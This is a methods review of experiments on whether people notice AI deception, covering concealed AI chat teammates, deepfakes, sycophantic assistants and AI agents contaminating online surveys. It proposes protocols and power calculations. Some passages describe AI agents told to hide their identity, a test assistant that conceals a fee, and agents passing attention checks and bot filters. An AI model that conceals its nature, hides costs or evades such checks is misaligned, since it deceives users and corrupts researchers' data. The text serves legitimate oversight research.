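In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) studied concealed AI identity with 905 people, who chatted by text for ten minutes in groups of three. Some groups were entirely human, while others included one or two AI agents. The researchers gave each agent either a supportive or a contrarian manner and told it never to reveal that it was AI. Participants learned that teammates might be AI only after the chat, when the researchers asked them to label each teammate "human", "AI" or "not sure".

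Participants labelled 30.8% of AI teammates and 27.6% of human teammates as AI. If "not sure" counts as not AI, d′ is about 0.09. With that sensitivity, someone asked to pick the AI from one AI and one human teammate would be right about 53% of the time.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* gives the counts needed to try other ways of scoring "not sure". Participants gave that answer for 110 of 685 AI teammates and 147 of 887 human teammates. The paper covers 786 people and probably draws on the same experiment, since it also reports enrolling 905, so it isn't an independent replication.

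| How "not sure" counts | AI teammates scored as AI | Human teammates scored as AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As "not AI" | 31.7% | 27.6% | 0.12 |
| Left out | 37.7% | 33.1% | 0.12 |
| As "AI" | 47.7% | 44.2% | 0.09 |
| As a mistake, whoever the teammate was | 31.7% | 44.2% | −0.33 |

The first three methods give almost the same answer because people were unsure about AI teammates as often as about human ones. The last gives a negative d′, which would normally mean that people were systematically mistaking AI for humans and humans for AI. Here, d′ is negative because the method counts "don't know" answers as errors.

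Yan and colleagues counted "not sure" answers as incorrect in their detection index, which adds the share of AI teammates correctly identified to the share of human teammates correctly identified, then subtracts 1. The index is supposed to be zero at chance, but their overall percentages give 0.308 + 0.558 − 1 = −0.13. Someone who answered "not sure" about everyone would get the same score as someone who got everyone wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by requiring a best guess and asking separately how sure the person is.

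The chats did contain clues to which member was the AI, since a statistical model trained on features of other groups' messages identified it 95% of the time in groups of two people and one AI. Participants tended to think slow repliers were human, but across the whole sample, slower repliers were more likely to be AI after controlling for other features of the messages.

People who fail to identify an AI can still notice how it behaves. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the contrarian agents' supportiveness at 4.47 and the supportive agents' at 5.77, so they noticed the behaviour that the hidden instructions produced. The identity question couldn't show whether they suspected that anyone had planned this behaviour.

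### Becoming suspicious and searching for deception

An experiment can test whether people become suspicious without a prompt, or whether they can detect deception when told to look for it. Research on human lies also makes this distinction. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine describes hundreds of experiments in which people had to sort truths from lies. They averaged 54% correct, compared with 50% for guessing, and believed more often than they doubted, even though they knew some of the messages might be lies. According to Levine's *truth-default theory*, people ordinarily don't consider whether a message is honest unless something prompts them to. *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019) reports that people rarely assess honesty spontaneously.

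Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested both questions with videos of the actor Tom Cruise. The deception here was the work of an artist using AI, not of an AI system acting alone, but the design would work equally well for a chatbot. They randomly assigned about 1,080 people in Britain to three groups:

- 361 people watched five genuine videos without a warning.
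- 354 people watched four of those videos and a deepfake, also without a warning.
- 365 people watched the same videos as the second group, after learning what deepfakes are and that at least one of the five was fake.

The unwarned groups then said whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Of those who had seen the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% of those who had seen only genuine videos. Because the rates were so similar, the 32.9% can't be read as the share of people who spotted the deepfake. Allowing for chance, the deepfake could have raised the rate by at most about 6 points, so no more than about 9% of viewers noticed something because of it.

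Among warned viewers who picked exactly one of the five videos, roughly 40% chose the deepfake, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Only 21.6% of the whole warned group picked the deepfake alone, which is close to the guessing rate, because nearly half picked more than one video and so could not be counted as correct. Warned viewers therefore had some ability to find the deepfake but also strongly tended to suspect genuine videos.

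The results don't show how much the warning helped, because the warned and unwarned groups answered different questions. To measure that, Lewis and colleagues would have needed to ask both groups the same question and add a group that received a warning but saw only genuine videos. They would then have to warn participants that some videos might be fake, so that the warning was true for everyone.

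The table shows what each experiment can answer.

| Study | When people were asked to judge | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Before and after each piece of AI feedback, but only about the statement | Influence on belief |
| Palod and colleagues | With each answer | Instructed search |
| Wen and colleagues | With each output | Instructed search |
| Yan and colleagues | After the chat, with "AI" as an option | Recognition after an unsuspecting conversation |
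| Lewis and colleagues, unwarned | After the videos, with an open question | Unprompted suspicion |
| Lewis and colleagues, warned | After the videos, having learned beforehand that at least one was fake | Instructed search |

Of these five studies, only the one by Lewis and colleagues measured something close to unprompted suspicion. Even their open question was a mild prompt, because it suggested there might be something to notice.

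The experiment on AI teammates falls between the two kinds of test. *Socially fluent AI* describes its setting as one where nothing prompts suspicion. This was true of the chat, but participants then rated how human each teammate seemed and chose between "human", "AI" and "not sure". They explained their choice only after seeing those options, so an explanation that mentions AI doesn't show that the person had considered it during the chat. An open question about each teammate before the ratings would have provided better evidence.

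Nobody seems to have counted how often papers use results from participants who were told to look for deception as evidence of what people notice unprompted. Of these five papers, *Socially fluent AI* comes closest to using results this way. Palod and colleagues also draw conclusions about users in general from people they paid to judge each answer.

Experiments that tell people to look for deception are better evidence about everyday use when participants fail than when they succeed. People who can't find deception when told to look are unlikely to find it unprompted, but if participants succeed, an ordinary user might still never think to check. The false alarm rate in these experiments is also a poor guide to everyday use, since the instruction gives people a reason to suspect honest outputs.

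### When the researchers deceive participants

To study unsuspecting people, researchers usually have to hide something from them, and disciplines disagree about how much deception is acceptable. *The AI that wasn't* (Collins, 2025) quotes the economist Andreas Ortmann as saying that active deception is "factually banned in laboratory experimental economics". Some economics journals reject papers without review if the experiments used it. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers commonly accept deception.

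The economists object to telling participants something false, not to leaving things unsaid. Lewis and colleagues didn't tell their unwarned viewers that one of the videos was fake. In the experiment on AI teammates, the researchers told people that they would work with other participants, which was false in groups with two AI agents. The agents also had instructions to keep up the pretence if anyone asked.

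Collins points out that researchers often misdescribe the AI as well. For example, Buçinca and colleagues tested people with a simulated AI and wrote its answers themselves so that they could control its mistakes. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that a model was 85% accurate when its accuracy on the test cases was 66.5%, and chose practice trials that fitted the claim.

Researchers can sometimes control how often an AI is wrong without inventing its mistakes. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) studied how well people spotted liars in transcripts of a television game show with help from AI advisers of different quality. They collected GPT-4's real guesses for 132 transcripts, 74 right and 58 wrong, and sampled from these to create advisers that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. With the worst adviser, people who didn't know how bad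 it was became less accurate than they had been alone, while people who knew did not.

A drawback of this method is that the transcripts GPT-4 misjudged may be harder for people too. Participants' own guesses were below chance on the transcripts used for the worst adviser. Comparing people who knew the adviser's accuracy with people who didn't avoids this problem when both groups judge the same transcripts.

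One reason for the economists' norm is that deception in one study can bias the results of others. Many online participants take part in many studies, and those who learn afterwards that a teammate was fake may doubt the next one. Suppose 5% of unsuspecting people would notice an AI teammate unprompted, compared with 40% of people deceived in an earlier study. If a fifth of the sample had been deceived before, 12% of the sample would notice, instead of 5%. Participants might also suspect real people, which would increase false alarms.

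Collins argues for this effect but gives no data on its size. Recruitment platforms can stop people from taking the same study twice, but this doesn't exclude people who have taken a similar one. A team can ask about earlier experience at the end of the study, so that the question doesn't raise suspicion during the task. Comparing experienced with inexperienced participants would still give only suggestive evidence, since the two groups may differ in other ways.

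*Debriefing* means telling participants after a study what really happened. It can correct false beliefs about the study, but beliefs that people formed during the study are harder to correct. Danry and colleagues told participants that some of the AI's feedback was "simply deceptive". That wording doesn't identify which of the 20 verdicts were false, so someone who believed a false headline might go on believing it. Lewis and colleagues took a better approach by telling viewers which video was fake.

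Even a specific correction may not undo the influence of a deception. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports that deepfakes still influenced people who had been warned about them. A warning isn't the same as a debriefing, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosure undoes the influence. Yan and colleagues gave participants a full debriefing and received no complaints. This suggests that few people were upset, but it is little evidence that participants' beliefs or their trust in online teammates had recovered.

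To measure how well a debriefing corrects false beliefs, researchers could ask participants to rate the same headlines again a week later. If a random half received a general statement and the other half received a list of every false verdict with the correct answer, comparing their ratings would show how much the list helps. The researchers would then need to give the first half the list as well. Even a thorough debriefing cannot make participants unsuspecting again, and it may leave them warier in the next study.

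## Recommended protocols

The best rule for choosing a design, which Greenwald proposed for psychology generally, is to give participants the same exposure as the people whose behaviour the team wants to predict.

An experiment about someone who uses one assistant at home and never sees a warning should assign each participant to one condition. For a reviewer who moves between several AI systems every day, a within-subject design may be better. I find the argument for matching the design to real use convincing, but nobody seems to have tested whether matched designs predict real oversight better.

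We partly know in which direction a mismatch is likely to bias the results. List writes in *The Experimentalist Looks Within* that people generally behave more rationally and follow social norms more closely in within-subject experiments than in between-subject ones. If overseers do the same, a within-subject experiment will make people who use only one assistant look more capable than they are.

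To study how a treatment works as people gain experience, Greenwald suggests giving each person one treatment and measuring performance at several levels of practice. Many oversight questions have this form, because a user may check hundreds of answers from the same assistant. A good default is therefore to vary the treatment between people and the outputs within people, although this requires a larger sample than varying both within people.

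The main exception is when experts are scarce. With 24 radiologists, a between-subject experiment has 80% power only for effects of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, while a within-subject one can detect effects of 0.6 (if the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.5). A team that uses a within-subject design for this reason should train people until they stop improving, counterbalance the order and publish the first-period estimate, even if it is imprecise. Conversely, if one condition teaches people something they can't forget, the team should vary it between people, even when real reviewers switch between conditions every day.

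### A protocol for AI errors

This protocol tests whether a warning helps people catch a chatbot's mistakes.

| Element | What to do |
|---|---|
| Assignment | Randomly give each person the warning or no warning for the whole session. |
| Seeded errors | Write 48 answers, each in a correct and a faulty version, and divide them into six sets of eight. Show each person one set in its faulty version and four sets in their correct versions, and leave one set out. Use every faulty set equally often in both groups. |
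| Placement | Put two errors at random positions in each block of eight or ten answers until all eight have appeared (four blocks of ten). |
| Instructions | Ask everyone to flag answers that contain a mistake. Explain the payments, but don't say how many answers are wrong. |
| Incentives | On top of a flat fee, pay 20 cents for each error flagged and deduct 5 cents for each correct answer flagged. |
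| Feedback | Give none until the end. |
| Order of questions | Ask for a flag and a confidence rating after each answer. At the end, ask open questions about the AI and the study, then for trust ratings, then whether the person saw a warning. |
| Primary outcome | Compare the share of seeded errors that each group flags, and report the false-alarm rates beside it. |
| Analysis | Keep everyone in, and treat both people and answers as samples. |

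Each person checks 40 answers, eight of them wrong. Every answer has a correct and a wrong version, so a difference between the hit and false-alarm rates can't come from the wrong answers being about harder subjects.

There are four correct answers for every wrong one, and participants earn four times as much for a hit as they lose for a false alarm, so flagging everything earns the same as flagging nothing. The most profitable criterion is therefore neutral (c = 0).

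Neither group is told the AI's error rate, because participants learn something from a warning about how often the AI fails, and telling everyone the rate would remove some of the treatment. The team therefore cannot justifiably call any participant's flagging irrational.

A probit regression separates better detection from readier flagging:

z(chance of a flag) = b₀ + b₁ × faulty + b₂ × warned + b₃ × (faulty × warned)

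"Faulty" is ½ for a faulty answer and −½ for a correct one, and "warned" is 1 with the warning and 0 without it. Then b₃ is the change in d′ and b₂ is the fall in the criterion. For the two checkers in the opening numerical example, b₃ is −0.01 and b₂ is 0.52. The regression should also let people differ in how readily they flag answers and how well they tell faulty answers from correct ones. It should let answers differ in difficulty and in how much the warning helps with them.

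Varying the warning between people has strong support, because a warning can teach people to check. Withholding feedback has weaker support, because some reviewers find out at work what they missed. A study of those reviewers should give both groups feedback. The 20% error rate is a compromise, because at a more realistic 2%, a participant would have to review 400 answers to see eight errors.

### How many people and how many errors

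Suppose the team expects the warning to raise detection from 40% to 55%. At these rates, a yes-or-no flag has a variance of about 2,440 squared percentage points. Suppose long-run detection rates in each condition have a standard deviation of 20 points between people and 20 points between errors. Each source of variation then accounts for 400 of the 2,440, which leaves 1,640 for chance. Suppose also that the warning's effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between people and 20 points between errors.

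If N people each see k errors from a pool of K, the formulas in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* give the estimated effect a variance of about

between subjects = 4 × 400/N + 4 × 1,640/(Nk) + 20²/K

within subjects = 10²/N + 4 × 1,640/(Nk) + 20²/K

Only a larger pool of errors reduces the last term. The table gives the approximate number of people needed for 80% power when each person sees eight errors. In the within-subject version, four of the eight come with the warning and four without.

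| Errors in the pool | Between-subject | Within-subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (everyone sees the same ones) | Impossible | Impossible |
| 24 | 230 | 95 |
| 48 | 125 | 50 |
| 96 | 100 | 40 |

With only eight errors, power can't rise above about 45%, however many people take part. Real studies often have few items. The review cites a meta-analysis of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets. Writing 48 errors seems sensible, because in the between-subject version, going from 24 errors to 48 reduces the number of participants needed by over 100, while going from 48 to 96 reduces it by only about 25.

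The within-subject version needs 50 people instead of 125, but only if carryover is equal in both orders. If carryover shrinks the apparent effect from 15 points to 9, as in the earlier worked example, the within-subject version also needs about 125 people if the variation in the effect shrinks in proportion, and about 600 if the variation stays the same. In either case, the estimate still averages 9 points rather than 15.

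These formulas treat flags as ordinary scores, which is a fair approximation when detection is near 50%. The standard deviations are guesses that a pilot study should replace. The variation in the warning's effect from one error to another matters most and is the hardest to estimate from a small pilot.

### A protocol for sycophancy

Here participants use one assistant, answer questions about it and then use a second. Half of them meet the same assistant twice.

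| Element | What to do |
|---|---|
| Assignment | Randomly give each person one of four sequences: ordinary twice, sycophantic twice, ordinary then sycophantic, or sycophantic then ordinary. |
| Seeded agreement | Choose 12 problems that about half of pilot participants get wrong, and use six in each session. The sycophantic assistant endorses every answer, while the ordinary one judges each answer on its merits. |
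| Placement | Randomise the order of the problems, and use each problem equally often in both sessions. |
| Instructions | Ask people to answer each problem, discuss it with the assistant and give a final answer. Don't mention agreement or a comparison. |
| Incentives | Pay for each correct final answer. |
| Feedback | Give none until the end. |
| Questions after session one | Ask how the person would describe the assistant to a friend, then ask for ratings of helpfulness, trust and willingness to use it again. |
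| Questions after session two | Repeat those questions. Then ask what the study was about, whether the two assistants were the same, and how often each one disagreed. |
| Primary outcome | Count the people whose first description says that the assistant agreed too readily. The scorers shouldn't know who had which assistant. |
| Analysis | Compare the two assistants after session one. For later answers, compare people who switched with people who didn't. |

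If a participant gets half the problems wrong, the sycophantic assistant will endorse about three wrong answers and three right ones in a session. The team can therefore tell participants who noticed the assistant agreeing with wrong answers from those who dislike all agreement.

The first description comes from people who have used only one assistant, as is the case for most users. With 400 people, 200 per assistant, the study has 80% power to detect a difference if 5% describe the ordinary assistant as too agreeable and 13% describe the sycophantic one that way. It has the same power to detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in the first ratings.

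The people who use the same assistant twice are the control group for the question about noticing a difference. *Threats to Internal Validity for Within-subjects Designs*, a Hanover College teaching handout, notes that adding a control group rules out most threats to a within-subject study. If 30% of the control group report a difference, the study can reliably detect a rise to about 44% among people who switched. Testing whether a previous assistant changes how much people like the next one is harder and would take roughly 1,180 people, as calculated earlier.

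Support for this protocol is moderate. There is good evidence that false reports of noticing are common, but most of it comes from other tasks. The protocol also uses only problems with correct answers, so it leaves out quarrels and other personal matters, where people may welcome agreement most. To cover those, the team could have independent judges decide in advance whether each participant's account deserves support, but this takes more work and gives a less certain answer key.

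### A protocol for deception

This protocol tests an aid, such as a button that shows the assistant's sources. The experimenter collects one answer from each participant while they do not suspect deception, before telling anyone to look for it.

| Element | What to do |
|---|---|
| Assignment | Randomly give each person a deceptive or an honest assistant, with or without the aid. |
| Critical event | Have the assistant answer ten questions about savings accounts. At a random point between the fifth and eighth, the deceptive assistant hides a fee on the account that its instructions tell it to promote. The honest one mentions the fee. |
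| Instructions | Ask people to choose an account. Don't describe the assistant as honest, and don't ask anyone to evaluate it. |
| Incentives | Pay a bonus for choosing the best account. |
| Feedback | Give none before the questions. |
| Order of questions | Record the choice and any checking. Then ask whether anything about the assistant stood out, then whether the person doubted anything it said, then whether it seemed to favour an account. |
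| Search phase | Tell everyone that some of the next 20 answers may be deceptive, and make ten of them so, in random order. Ask for a best guess and a confidence rating on each, and pay for correct judgments. |
| Primary outcome | Compare the share of people in the deceptive and honest groups who voice suspicion in answer to the first open question. |
| Analysis | Analyse the critical event between people. Use the regression from the first protocol for the search phase, with the aid in place of the warning. |

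At the end, the team should tell participants which answers were misleading and correct each one.

If 5% of people with the honest assistant and 15% of people with the deceptive one voice suspicion, the team needs about 140 people per group to detect the effect of the deception. Testing the aid takes many more people. If it raises the 15% to 25% and leaves the 5% unchanged, the team needs about 320 people in each of the four groups to detect that improvement, or nearly 1,300 in all.

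A stricter score can reduce the number of participants needed. If the team counts only people who mention the hidden fee, false alarms should be rare, and the 400 people calculated earlier, all with the deceptive assistant, would be enough to tell 10% from 20%. The team could then use much smaller groups with an honest assistant to check that false alarms are rare. However, this score misses people who sensed something was wrong but couldn't say what.

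The search phase helps explain failures. If people who missed the hidden fee do well once they know to look, they probably lacked suspicion rather than ability. If they do badly even when they know to look, an aid that only raises suspicion is unlikely to help. The two detection rates aren't directly comparable, because the outputs and the questions differ.

The argument for one critical event per person is strong whenever the aim is to predict how unsuspecting users behave, but there is little direct evidence for it. The closest example is the experiment with the Tom Cruise deepfake. A team studying professional investigators, who look for deception from the start, can skip the unsuspecting phase and save most of the money.

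### A hybrid that tests the design itself

A team that can't decide between the designs can randomise people to a one-condition or a two-condition version of the same experiment. Everyone checks two batches. The one-condition groups are the always-warned and never-warned groups suggested earlier for measuring carryover. The detection rates from the earlier worked example would give the following results.

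| Version | Sequence | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | Unwarned, unwarned | 40% | 40% |
| One condition | Warned, warned | 55% | 55% |
| Two conditions | Unwarned, warned | 40% | 55% |
| Two conditions | Warned, unwarned | 55% | 52% |

Different comparisons between these groups answer different questions.

| Quantity | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment effect on newcomers | Warned minus unwarned in the first batch, using everyone | 55 − 40 = 15 points |
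| Carryover from having been warned | Second batch: "warned, unwarned" minus "unwarned, unwarned" | 52 − 40 = 12 points |
| Carryover from having been unwarned | Second batch: "unwarned, warned" minus "warned, warned" | 55 − 55 = 0 points |
| Effect of the design on the estimate | Two-condition estimate minus one-condition estimate | 9 − 15 = −6 points |

Carryover in this table means any lasting effect of the first batch, including contrast. To isolate contrast, the team can ask everyone to rate the first batch twice, once right after it and again at the end. Suppose people who use a sycophantic assistant in both sessions lower their rating of the first session by 0.1 points, while people who switch to an ordinary assistant for the second session lower it by 0.5. The extra 0.4 points is a contrast effect on judgment. Habits formed in the first session can't explain it, because both groups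 had the same first session. This method works less well for warnings, because a warning in the second batch also gives people new information about the first.

If scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting the 12-point carryover takes about 400 people across the four groups. Measuring the 6-point difference between the designs takes about 1,570, assuming a correlation of 0.5. The hybrid is therefore too expensive for most single studies and best suits a warning or interface that several teams plan to test. Its statistical reasoning is sound, but no published oversight experiment seems to have used it.

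Software can help teams plan and run these studies. *PLanet* (Bielicke, Berger and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works out which effects an assignment scheme can test and warns when a design is open to carryover. The tool could express 14 of the 15 published experiments tested. Its check for a treatment effect requires that no participant repeats a condition, so a team would probably have to enter the one-condition and two-condition versions separately. *StudyAlign* (Lehmann and Buschek, 2025) presents an open-source system that connects working AI prototypes to questionnaires, counterbalances the conditions and logs what participants do.

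### Participants who use AI to do the checking

If an online participant asks another chatbot whether an answer is right, the experiment measures that chatbot's ability, not the participant's. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* distinguishes such partial use of AI from full delegation, where an AI agent completes the whole study. Both would distort the results in the same way. Suppose a warning raises the share of errors that unaided participants catch from 40% to 55%, but 8% of participants use an AI that catches 90% with or without the warning. The unwarned group then appears to catch 44% of errors, and the warning's measured effect falls from 15 percentage points to 13.8. If 41% use AI, the unwarned group appears to catch about 60%, and the effect falls to about 9 points.

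AI agents can take surveys. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human. The agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, according to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026).

Researchers disagree about how often AI agents answer online surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and estimated that agents made up 1% or less of respondents on every platform except MTurk, where they made up 11% to 16%. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested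 in person.

The low figures may leave out some agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detection tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, and the study's lead author works for Prolific, which made the tool and sells access to participants. The high figures may include careless people, who are probably more common online than among volunteers tested in person.

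On the better platforms, participants who get help from AI seem to be a bigger problem than AI agents. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a privacy survey in mid-2025 and suspected AI use in 8% of responses on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. Their main rule was to suspect anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. That rule would fail in most oversight experiments, because participants respond by clicking a flag, so someone who consults a chatbot about an answer has nothing to paste.

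No single check is enough to detect AI agents completing a survey. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents complete a survey 40 times each. A hidden instruction to insert planted text caught five of them every time, a log of paste attempts caught two others, and Google's reCAPTCHA caught the remaining two. Together, the three checks would have exposed every run. Open-text answers separated agents from people best. But the tests, run in early 2026, used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, and nobody had tuned the agents to evade detection.

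These findings suggest several precautions for oversight experiments:

- *Recruit from a direct panel, not from MTurk.* Direct panels cost more per person, but they were the cheapest per usable response in the ten-platform study. The support is good.
- *Ask people to work without other tools.* Xu and Malkin suspected nobody in a group of 50 who had been asked to avoid AI, compared with four of 50 who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The request costs almost nothing. In a deception study, it shouldn't mention AI, which could make people suspicious of the assistant.
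- *Log copying and pasting, but don't block them.* When Xu and Malkin blocked both on MTurk, 29% of responses were useless, such as "yes" in answer to an open question. A log alone isn't proof of AI use, since 31% of participants in their other groups copied or pasted something.
- *Ask for a written reason after a few of the flags.* This gives the team text to examine. It also slows participants down and may make them check more carefully, so both groups need the same request.
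- *Put a bot check before the treatment.* In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 people on Prolific passed an optical test that took about 11 seconds. That shows the test is easy for people, not that it will stop the next agent.
- *Ask about AI use at the end, and say that the answer won't affect payment.* This is cheap but weak. Every Prolific participant in the privacy survey denied using AI, including those whose behaviour suggested otherwise.

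As with other exclusions, dropping participants for using a chatbot is safe only if they fail a check before the treatment, because a treatment such as a warning may prompt people to get a second opinion from one. The main analysis should include anyone who comes under suspicion later, and a second analysis can leave them out to show how much they affect the results. If real overseers often consult a second AI, the team could instead allow participants to do so and record it.

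The most reliable alternative is to test people in person, which costs far more and usually means a smaller and less varied sample.

### What to report

Readers can reassess an experiment only if the paper gives them the necessary figures. Most of the following fit in an appendix:

- *The assignment procedure*, including every sequence of conditions and how the team matched outputs to conditions. Lehmann and Buschek found that papers on AI prototypes were often unclear about how the researchers had implemented their procedures.
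- *The first-period estimate* and its confidence interval, next to the estimate from all the data. Authors should explain that the first-period estimate is less precise by design.
- *Results for each order and condition.* With two conditions and two orders, this means four averages, from which readers can calculate the carryover gap.
- *Counts of hits and false alarms*, with the number of wrong and correct outputs behind them. Percentages alone hide how few errors each person saw.
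- *Results for each seeded error*, so that readers can see whether one or two errors produced the whole effect.
- *The exact wording, order and timing of every probe*, along with the scoring rules and the answers from people for whom "no difference" was correct.
- *The carryover needed to overturn the result*, for any significant within-subject effect. By the formula given earlier, an estimate 2.5 times its standard error loses significance if a carryover gap of 43% of the estimate has inflated it. The average gap in the eight survey papers was 35%, so such a result would have little to spare.
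- *Checks for AI use*, with the number of people flagged in each condition and what the team did with their data. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers said they had seen AI-generated responses in their own studies, and about one in seven of those 44 had kept the responses without treating them differently.

The recommendation to report first-period estimates has the strongest support, because it rests on a mathematical result about what two-order designs can identify. The other recommendations are supported mainly by the mistakes they would have exposed in published experiments. The drawback of reporting results for each error is that published errors can end up in the training data of later models or become familiar to participants. Teams that plan to reuse their material could publish the results now and release the errors after their last study.
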